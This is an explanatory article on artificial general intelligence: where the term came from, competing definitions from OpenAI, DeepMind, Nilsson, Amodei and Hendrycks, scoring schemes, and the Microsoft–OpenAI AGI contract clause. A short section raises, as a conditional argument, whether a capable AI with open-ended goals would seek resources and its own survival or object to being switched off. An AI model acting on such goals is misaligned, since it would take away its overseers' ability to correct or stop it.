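# Artificial general intelligence: what it means, whether it would seek power, and whether it can be built

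## What the term means and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with abilities roughly as broad as a human being's. It is usually contrasted with narrow artificial intelligence, which does only one task, such as translating text, playing Go or predicting the shapes of proteins. *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, distinguishes the two by transfer, a general system's ability to apply what it has learned in a setting for which nobody prepared it. Beyond that, researchers disagree about what a machine would have to match, how well, and whether some existing systems already do.

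### Breadth and level

George Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, shows that a system's generality and its level of intelligence are separate dimensions by comparing a pocket calculator with the first large language models. The calculator multiplies faster and more reliably than any person but cannot write a sentence. The early language models wrote clumsy and often false prose, but they could attempt an answer to almost any question.

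In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind used the same separation to build a classification called Levels of AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes its definition of performance as "the depth of an AI system's capabilities", meaning how the system compares with humans on a given task. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level of performance, so it depends on the target chosen. Much of the argument over whether a system is "general" is about which target to use. The calculator covers arithmetic whether the target is a relevant attempt or beating every human. The early language model covers essays, recipes and computer code under the first target, but next to nothing under the second.

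The DeepMind scheme divides AGI into levels of performance. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes a Competent general system as one that performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an Expert one at the 90th, a Virtuoso at the 99th, and a Superhuman one above everybody. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, rates as Virtuoso but narrow, and the systems of about 2024 had reached only the lowest general level, Emerging. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the scheme grades autonomy separately, so a system's ratings for performance and generality do not depend on how far it acts without human direction.

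Making a system general also makes it harder for the system to excel at one task. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) observed that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would not have become champion if its designers had also required it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose patients.

### Language models, agents and tests

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, or parameters. Engineers train it on an enormous body of text to predict the next word. The training procedure compares the network's prediction for a passage with the word that actually came next, adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats this an immense number of times. A network cannot reliably finish "The capital of Mongolia is" without having learned some geography.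 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, argues that next-word prediction is a special kind of task because a model has to learn so much else to master it that it becomes general. After training a model to predict words, developers train it further to follow instructions instead of merely continuing a text.

Much of this further training is reinforcement learning. The system tries something, a human judge or an automatic check gives the result a score (the reward), and the procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely next time. The trainers need a way to tell better results from worse, but they don't have to supply the right answer. Unlike next-word prediction, which pushes a model towards what people would have written, reinforcement learning pushes it towards whatever earns reward, whether or not a person would have done it that way. Reinforcement learning therefore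 matters a great deal to arguments about machines' goals.

An agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps to achieve a goal. A language model that answers one question and stops is hardly an agent. Developers turn it into one by adding software, called a harness, that lets it plan, call other programs, keep notes and respond to the results. The harness complicates any claim about how intelligent the model is. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) compare the problem to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. They would still test the model together with its harness, because that is what people use.

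The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* compares benchmarks to student exams, including the risk of cheating. If the questions and answers were in the training text, a high score may reflect memory rather than reasoning. Burnell and colleagues therefore ask for private test questions and for human volunteers who take the same tests under the same conditions.

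### The history of the term

The founders of artificial intelligence wanted to build thinking machines comparable to humans in the 1950s, before the term "artificial general intelligence" existed. Pei Wang (2007), in the online primer *Artificial General Intelligence*, describes how their most ambitious projects failed and how the mainstream of the field turned to special-purpose programs in the 1970s and 1980s. By the 1990s the original aim had become slightly disreputable. Ben Goertzel, one of the few who still pursued it, told Musser that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase".

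The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), by Mark Gubrud at the University of Maryland. Gubrud devoted most of the paper to self-replicating molecular factories and the wars they might start, and treated AI as a further danger. He argued that human beings had always limited the pace of military production, because they get tired, make mistakes and resist orders, and that a general replacement for the human brain would remove that limit. He used the phrase, which did not catch on, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for people in essentially any industrial or military operation. They did not have to be conscious or be copies of the brain.

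The term resurfaced a few years later, when Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on broadly capable AI. Their working title was *Real AI*, which Goertzel knew was provocative, since narrow AI is real too. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011) that he emailed friends about the title, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel was lukewarm about the term but preferred it to "strong AI", which seemed to imply that existing programs were weak and which philosophers already used for something else. He also found it useful that "general" echoed the g factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

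The participants' accounts of the coinage differ slightly. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date it to 2001, while Goertzel dates it to about 2002. Peter Voss, who wrote a chapter for the book, told an Intel interviewer that he, Goertzel and Legg chose the phrase together. His chapter, which was online by August 2002, gives the forthcoming book's title as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, so the phrase was in the planned subtitle by then.

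Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, presented the term as a name for work that had so far been low-profile. Their book described AGI systems as having "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", as solving varied complex problems in varied contexts, and as learning to solve problems unknown to them at their creation. Voss put even more emphasis on learning, holding that a system shows general intelligence by acquiring skills, not by already having many. His own project aimed at roughly the cognitive level of an animal, so a machine as adaptable as a dog could have counted as a modest AGI. Some researchers later wrote "human-level artificial general intelligence", which suggests that AGI alone did not have to mean human-level. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* uses the full phrase in its abstract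 and shortens it to AGI in the same sentence.

Goertzel and the futurist Bruce Klein held the first AGI workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and about 40 people came. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Goertzel says he realised there how many AI researchers had ambitions to build AGI, and even projects, that they kept quiet to protect their reputations. Annual conferences, which were not tied to any one method, began in 2008, and a journal followed in 2009.

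Companies then adopted the term. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, another founder of DeepMind, gave a talk in San Francisco on approaches to building AGI. A profile on the Society of Petroleum Engineers website describes him hesitating before he said "AGI". That reluctance had gone by January 2023, when Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) lists achieving AGI among the partnership's purposes. OpenAI's charter had by then tied the term to economically valuable work, and in September 2026 the company suggested that AGI had arrived or was about to.

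During these years, the range of tasks AGI was expected to cover shrank, while the level of ability people had in mind rose. Science News traces the narrowing from everything a human can do, including making coffee and fixing cars, to everything a human can do at a computer, and then to most of the economically valuable computer tasks. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious or has a soul. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from Marine Corps University Press, defines AGI as an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains. Once talk of AGI had become commonplace, "superintelligence" became the more exciting label, which an October 2025 article excerpted by Mind Matters News described as "AGI but better!"

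A small, unfashionable research community used the term AGI for years before it could have helped sell anything. The research institute AI Now is therefore wrong about the term's history when it calls AGI "purely a marketing term", a description that *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* cites with approval. The criticism applies better to how some companies use the term now.

### Terms that people confuse with AGI

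A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. The AGI pioneers expected machines to reach this level because, as Goertzel told Musser, "The human level is an arbitrary point." That is a prediction about what comes after AGI, not part of what "AGI" means. *AI as IA* (2025) notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom also envisaged "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly surpass people in one field and have no use outside it.

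"Human-level AI" is an older phrase that doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. Surveys of experts use a similar term, "high-level machine intelligence", but define it in different ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports that one survey defined it as machines that carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, while another defined it as machines that outperform humans at every task. A machine could meet the first definition and still be worse than the best practitioner in every profession. "General-purpose AI", the term used in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), involves no comparison with humans. It covers any system that can perform a wide variety of tasks, so nobody disputes that it exists.

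Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, whatever its abilities. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between a capability existing, people deploying it, and society changing. In a 2023 survey they cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. These dates are sensitive to wording, and forecasts have moved since, but the 69-year gap means that respondents treated the ability to do a job and the loss of the job as separate events. A narrow system might also transform society if it were powerful enough in a field such as medicine or weapons.

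Whether a machine is conscious, meaning whether it has experiences at all, is a separate question. Gubrud set it aside in 1997, and *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) also treats consciousness as conceptually distinct from general intelligence, so that a system might have either without the other. People confuse the two partly because some people use "strong AI" as a synonym for AGI, while in the philosopher John Searle's usage it concerns whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. An engineer can find out whether a machine does a job or learns a skill by watching it, but this does not settle whether it has a mind.

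### Three separate questions

Disputes about AGI often mix three questions. The first is what should count as AGI. The second is whether a sufficiently capable system would pursue open-ended goals, which have no point of completion, and so seek resources and its own survival. The third is whether anyone can build such a system, in principle or with current methods. Wang lists the definition of AGI and the possibility of building it as separate problems for the field, and Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from its propensities, meaning what it will tend to do.

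A system could be general without having open-ended goals. Suppose a machine answers questions in every field as well as a good expert, then does nothing until the next question. It would meet many definitions of AGI, but its breadth alone would give it no reason to want more computers or object to being switched off. Whether training would produce such a machine in practice has to be settled by argument and experiment. A narrow system could also have an open-ended goal. For example, a program that can only trade shares might pursue profit without limit.

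The argument about goals is also conditional: if a system is capable enough and has goals of a certain kind, it will tend to seek power. Proof that AGI is two centuries away would make the argument less urgent without affecting whether its reasoning is sound. Building AGI next year would not prove the argument sound either, since the machine might not have goals of that kind.

The separation is least clear when a definition includes agency. The 2007 book's definition requires autonomous self-control, Voss's requires goal-directed learning, and Sarma and colleagues list "autonomous goal-pursuit" among the definitions in use. These definitions make having goals of some sort part of what it means to be an AGI, but they don't require those goals to be open-ended. The definition also determines what builders have to achieve. Building Voss's animal-level learner is a very different engineering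 problem from building a machine that outperforms humans at every task, and success at the first would be weak evidence that the second is within reach.

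## Definitions based on the work a system can do

Some definitions of AGI depend only on what a machine can produce, not on how it works inside. Under such a definition, a program that does an accountant's job as well as an accountant counts as equally capable, even if it reaches its figures by a method no person would use.

### The OpenAI Charter

The best-known definition of this kind comes from the Charter that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published in April 2018. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

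"Highly autonomous" excludes tools that people have to direct step by step. A program that drafts excellent contracts but needs a lawyer to divide up the work, feed it each piece and check the results would not qualify, however much money it saved. The Charter doesn't specify how much supervision is too much, but some is presumably acceptable, since most human employees have a manager.

"Outperform humans" excludes a machine that only equals people, but it doesn't specify which people the machine must beat. A machine that translates better than the median translator but worse than the best one outperforms humans on one reading but not on another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the Charter also leaves quality, cost and time unspecified. A machine that did slightly worse work at a hundredth of the price might win every contract without outperforming anyone in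 the ordinary sense.

"Most economically valuable work" excludes narrow systems, since no single trade makes up most of the economy. It also excludes unpaid work, such as raising one's own children. Whether a system can do "most" work depends on how work is measured. Suppose an economy has ten workers, six earning $20,000 and four earning $80,000. A machine that can replace only the four better-paid workers can do 40% of the jobs but about 73% of the work as measured by wages. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, uses wages. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) describes his "Economic Turing Test", which an AI passes for a job if an employer would hire it without knowing that it was an AI. His threshold, which he prefers to call transformative AI, is passing the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

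When Microsoft invested in the company, OpenAI (2019) described AGI differently, as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one human. A machine that mastered twenty sciences but couldn't run a shop might meet this description but not the Charter's. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". More recently, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but did not define the term.

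### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed a similar standard in 2005. He wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". To pass it, "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". He would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. The Foresight Institute reprints his sample of 22 jobs, which includes financial examiner, computer programmer, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor.

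"Acceptably" is a lower standard than the Charter's "outperform", but Nilsson's test covers a wider range of work. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too hard, and he answered that humans do all of those things. No single human does all of them, however, so the test compares a machine with the entire workforce. MIRI's *What is AGI?*, which adopts the test as a working definition, concedes that this is a bit "unfair". It suggests making the test exact by listing important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each. It responds to the unfairness by arguing that an unusually able person with a lifetime to spend on each trade could pass nearly all the exams, and that a machine that never slept could train itself much faster. This argument relies on the machine's ability to learn, which the exams would not directly test.

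### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, sets a much higher standard in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He defines "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, meaning it can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. It can do anything a person working remotely can do, more skillfully than the most capable people. It can work alone for days or weeks, asking for clarification as needed. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The computers used to train it can run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together.

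Amodei summarises "powerful AI" as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The condition that it can run as millions of fast copies concerns hardware as much as ability. A model with the same skills would fail this condition if it ran as a single copy at human speed. The condition suits Amodei's purpose of identifying the level of AI that raises concerns for civilisation, because millions of fast copies are more dangerous than one slow one. Because "powerful AI" must be more skilled than the best humans, it is closer to superintelligence than to most definitions of AGI.

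### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's classification has no single threshold. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes only two degrees of generality, narrow and general, and gives examples of each. The examples date from September 2023, and a later revision of the paper renamed the "Virtuoso" level "Exceptional".

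| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none required | calculator software | people doing small online tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
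| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none (this would be superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate people. To earn a general rating, a system must perform at that level or better on most tasks. The language models of 2023 could write short essays at the Competent level, but their general rating was only Emerging because they were weak at mathematics and factual accuracy.

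The grid shows how far apart other definitions of AGI are. Morris and colleagues place the Charter's standard at about the Exceptional level and consider Competent the best match for many earlier definitions. Two people who agree about what every system can do may therefore disagree about whether AGI exists because they have different rows in mind.

Readers can't yet use the grid to settle a dispute about which row a system belongs in, because Morris and colleagues don't specify the tasks or the share of them that a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. They want a benchmark that testers keep adding tasks to, and they would deny a system a rating if testers found things that people can typically do but it can't. DeepMind's later framework, from Burnell and colleagues, starts from a list of mental abilities instead.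 According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the two-column scheme for treating generality as all or nothing, and in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* they proposed five degrees of it.

Autonomy, which the Charter makes a condition of AGI, has its own scale here, with five levels above "no AI":

- As a tool, AI handles minor sub-tasks while a person controls the work, as when a traveller uses an app to translate a sign.
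- As a consultant, it does something substantial, such as summarising a set of documents, but only when a person asks.
- As a collaborator, it coordinates goals and tasks with a person as an equal.
- As an expert, it leads the work and a person gives guidance.
- As an agent, it works entirely by itself.

A more capable system can be given a higher level of autonomy, but its users can choose a lower one. A hospital could own an Expert AGI and use it only to answer doctors' questions. The machine would still be an AGI under the DeepMind scheme. Under the Charter, the answer depends on whether "highly autonomous" describes what the machine could do or how the hospital uses it.

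### The case for judging by output

Morris and colleagues argue that what a machine can do is easier to measure than whether it can think, and matters more for its effects. If a program can replace a radiologist, the radiologist's job is at risk whether or not the program understands X-rays. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly defends economic definitions on the grounds that AGI matters because of its effects on work, so a definition tied to work measures what society cares about. The same paper also objects that economic value is not a property of a mind. A machine can displace workers because it is cheap, and it can match people at tasks nobody is paid to do. The defence therefore supports using economic definitions to predict social effects, but not to measure intelligence.

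Judging a system by its output is also difficult. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute warns that a machine that scores well on an exam written for people may be unable to do what people with that score can do. Morris and colleagues partly anticipate this problem by asking for realistic tasks that people value, even if they are hard to grade. They also distinguish what a system can do from what its users get from it. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, but suspect that it was only Competent in practice because most users couldn't write good enough instructions.

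### The Microsoft–OpenAI contract

For almost seven years, valuable commercial rights depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI agreed to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Fortune (2019) quotes Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, as saying that the company had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover the resulting system. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a decision its own board would make, and according to Fortune (2025), Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

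The two companies then reportedly defined AGI by profit. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information about an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

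Profit is easier to measure than work, but it doesn't show how general a system's abilities are. A company could make $100 billion from an addictive video app with no general abilities. A general system might never make a profit if its developer gave it away or if competitors sold something just as good. Fletcher and Vu Khan point out that the report leaves unclear how AGI would "generate" the money. If ordinary product income counts, OpenAI would eventually reach the threshold. The quoted wording refers to an ability to generate profits, which at least makes it a test of capability, but that ability would be hard to verify before OpenAI had earned close to the full amount.

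In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI, and would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. But its rights to models and products would last through 2032 and include models built after AGI, so a fixed date had replaced the AGI condition for some of the most valuable rights.

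On 27 April 2026, fixed dates replaced what remained of the AGI clause. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced, payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Willison concludes that the clause no longer exists, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports its removal. The immediate cause seems to have been that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft thought this might breach their contract.

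The companies' removal of the clause shows that the Charter's phrase works poorly as a contractual trigger, but not that experts would have been unable to recognise AGI, since they never put a declaration to the panel. Fletcher and Vu Khan add that such a threshold changes both parties' incentives and may reward them for postponing a declaration or staying vague about what their systems can do.

### Three hard cases

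Consider a system that does nearly all office work and no manual work. Its lack of manual skill doesn't disqualify it under Amodei's definition, which requires no body, or under Levels of AGI, which counts physical skill toward a system's generality but doesn't require it. The system fails Nilsson's full test, because eight of the 22 jobs in his sample are plainly manual, so it could do at most 14 of them, or 64%. That would be "most" of the sample, but whether the system meets the Charter's definition in a real economy depends on how one weights the jobs and on whether "work" includes manual work. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI didn't mean to include manual work, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. This is weak evidence, since companies close divisions for many reasons. Mitchell says that definitions in general dropped physical tasks because machines kept failing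 to handle objects well. That would be a poor reason to think that these tasks don't belong in a definition of general ability.

Automation can also drive down the price of the work that a definition counts. Suppose machines take over 60% of all paid work, measured by wages, and the price of that work falls almost to nothing. Nearly all wages then go to people doing the 40% that machines cannot do. Measured against the new economy, the machines do hardly any economically valuable work, and their makers could keep automating jobs indefinitely without reaching "most". Nilsson saw part of this problem. He expected many jobs to disappear, as the manufacture of buggy whips had, so he required only that machines be able to automate the jobs. Some forecasters fix a date, asking whether AI could feasibly automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025. But the result then depends on the date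 chosen. If someone had chosen 1800, when most of the world's work was farming, self-driving tractors and harvesters might have come close to meeting the Charter's definition.

A company could rent out a thousand programs, each of which does one job better than people do and can do nothing else. The Charter uses the plural "systems", so the whole collection might count as AGI although no program in it is general. (It would not count under the version VentureBeat quotes, which has "a highly autonomous system".) MIRI describes a smaller "Kludge AI", made by combining the best narrow programs, and denies that it would have general intelligence, because it couldn't necessarily transfer what it had learned or solve unfamiliar problems. But with enough narrow programs, a kludge would pass every vocational exam on MIRI's list.

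*Levels of AGI* can exclude the thousand programs because it counts learning new skills among the tasks of a general system. When a new occupation appears, the company can't automate it until its engineers build another program. If the company also owned a system that could build the new program without them, the whole collection could learn, and the case for calling it general would be much stronger. This difference doesn't matter to the workers the company has already displaced, and it would show only in a job that the existing programs don't cover.

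## Definitions based on human mental abilities

Other definitions are based on the mental abilities people use in their work. People can change jobs because they use the same memory, reasoning and language in every job, so a machine that matched them in these abilities should be able to change jobs too. Testing the abilities directly would also distinguish such a machine from a collection of a thousand single-job programs, because an examiner could set a puzzle that isn't part of any job.

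### The well-educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues give the most detailed definition of this kind. The group includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of how far they can go. They define an AGI as a machine that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its mental skills. The comparison is with one educated person, so the machine doesn't need the combined expertise of every profession. They leave out touch and movement because they want to measure a mind, not its sensors and motors. They also ignore economic value.

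Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which they call the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. Psychologists developed it by giving people many different mental tests and using factor analysis to find groups of tests on which the same people did well. Each such group suggests a shared ability. Suppose people with large vocabularies usually know a lot of history but are only slightly quicker than others at spotting a symbol on a crowded page. Vocabulary and history then probably draw on one ability, and symbol-spotting on another. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and processing speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory.

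Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the broad abilities into a list of ten, each worth ten points, and define an AGI as a system that scores all 100.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | everything from recognising letters to composing a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
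| On-the-spot reasoning | solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling what one knows, without inventing things | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
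| Speed | doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each ability divides into narrower ones with their own tests and pass marks. Induction, for example, is worth four of the ten points for reasoning and is tested with Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the solver works out which shape completes a pattern. A system earns nothing below the human median, half marks from the 50th percentile and full marks from the 90th. Systems take the test twice, once with pictures and once with verbal descriptions of the puzzles. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that leading models did worse than most people on the pictures but scored 15 to 40 points higher on the descriptions, which put them ahead of most people. The models probably had trouble seeing the puzzles rather than reasoning about them.

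These pass marks make "well-educated adult" a slightly misleading label. Nine people in ten would lose points on induction, and full marks in mathematics require multivariate calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, rather than just someone with a college degree, so a machine could match most graduates at everything and still score below 100%.

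GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage depends on how the test works. The examiners present information in one session and ask about it in a new one, with external tools switched off. In one task, the AI meets several fictional people, goes through 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then must say which one was the botanist. A model can't do this if its parameters stay fixed after training and each session starts with no record of earlier ones. Developers work around this by feeding the model long transcripts or letting it search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these methods "capability contortions", and argue that they are expensive and fail when material accumulates over weeks.

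Whether current methods can produce lasting learning is disputed. Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, and Hiscott expected lasting learning to require a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024, while ordinary engineering would probably close the other gaps. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. Khoja later wrote that newer models had strengthened this forecast.

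The website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the headline results of 2026 are hard to convert into points. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. That would add no points, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system has to discover the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Hendrycks and colleagues relate this benchmark to "adaptation", on which GPT-5 scored zero, so Astra would probably gain there, but adaptation is worth only one point. More than half of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked were in the three kinds of memory.

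### What an average hides

A high total score can hide a serious gap. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall but zero on memory storage, and be as impaired as a person with amnesia, so they recommend publishing the score for each ability. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) wants the total to reflect such gaps too. Fourati argues that strength in one ability can't make up for the absence of another, because abilities depend on each other, as reasoning does on working memory.

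Fourati's tool is the generalised mean. For $n$ scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and an exponent $p$, it is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + \dots + s_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}.$$

When $p = 1$, this is the arithmetic mean. As $p$ falls, low scores reduce the result more. At $p = 0$ the formula would divide by zero, so its limit is used instead. This is the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of the scores. At $p = -1$ the result is the harmonic mean, which low scores reduce even more, and as $p$ approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

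GPT-5's scores, in the order of the table, are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. They add up to 5.7, so the arithmetic mean is 57%. The geometric mean is zero because one of the scores, memory storage, is zero. If OpenAI had raised memory storage to 0.1, the arithmetic mean would have risen by only one point, to 58%. The product of the scores would have been about 0.00073, which gives a geometric mean of about 48.5%. Raising memory storage again, from 0.1 to 0.3, would have added only about six points to the geometric mean. The geometric mean is therefore much more sensitive to whether a system has an ability at all than to how good the system is at it after that.

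Fourati avoids exact zeros by replacing them with one in a million, and the result depends heavily on that choice. The profile above has a geometric mean of about 15% with one in a million, 31% with one in a thousand and about 8% with one in a billion, and nothing known about GPT-5 favours any of these values. Fourati's table gives 16%, starting from a total of 58% instead of 57%, although the accompanying text describes the result as "near zero".

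The measure that Fourati recommends averages $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. The amnesiac system, perfect in nine abilities and blank in the tenth, would score a little under 40% instead of 90%. Fourati argues that the new figures are more realistic because GPT-5's new score of 24% is closer than its old score of 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, an abstract puzzle benchmark on which two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are on different scales, and with enough benchmarks to choose from, one could find a match for almost any number.

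The criticism applies to the score as a measure of progress, not to the definition. A system with a gap in any ability cannot reach 100%, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* likewise interprets the definition as requiring parity across the full profile. Even Khoja's threshold of 95% limits how large a gap can go unnoticed in an average, because a system that loses fewer than five points in total must score more than half marks in every ability.

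### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework leaves the scores separate. Burnell and colleagues base their list on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients, and come up with eight basic faculties:

- Perception takes in information from the surroundings.
- Generation produces speech, text, movements and computer actions.
- Attention focuses on what matters and ignores the rest.
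- Learning acquires new knowledge and skills.
- Memory keeps track of information over time.
- Reasoning draws valid conclusions.
- Metacognition monitors and controls one's own thinking.
- Executive functions include planning, resisting impulses and switching between ways of thinking.

Two more faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten faculties to fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

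The procedure has three stages. Examiners first give the system a broad set of tasks that vary in format and difficulty, each testing a particular faculty, and an outside party checks the results. They then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty, which produces a profile of ten percentiles. A system below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness. One above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many real settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anybody in the sample.

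The middle standard is demanding because it requires a machine to beat the human median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated in people, only one person in 1,024 would do so. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be larger, but still well under half. A machine that meets this standard is therefore more evenly capable than the typical person.

Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with people. But their own framework is a plan for testing, and the profiles they show are of hypothetical systems. They say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that many of the good tests for other faculties are public, which makes high scores on them hard to trust.

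The two frameworks also differ on tools. Burnell and colleagues test a model together with its harness, however its memory works, so an assistant that writes notes to itself and reads them later could show good memory under their approach. Hendrycks and colleagues would have to decide whether the notes were an external tool. Burnell and colleagues face the same difficulty with internet search, because a system that looks up a historical date hasn't shown that it remembers the date. They leave such cases to be decided test by test.

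### Do human abilities fit machines?

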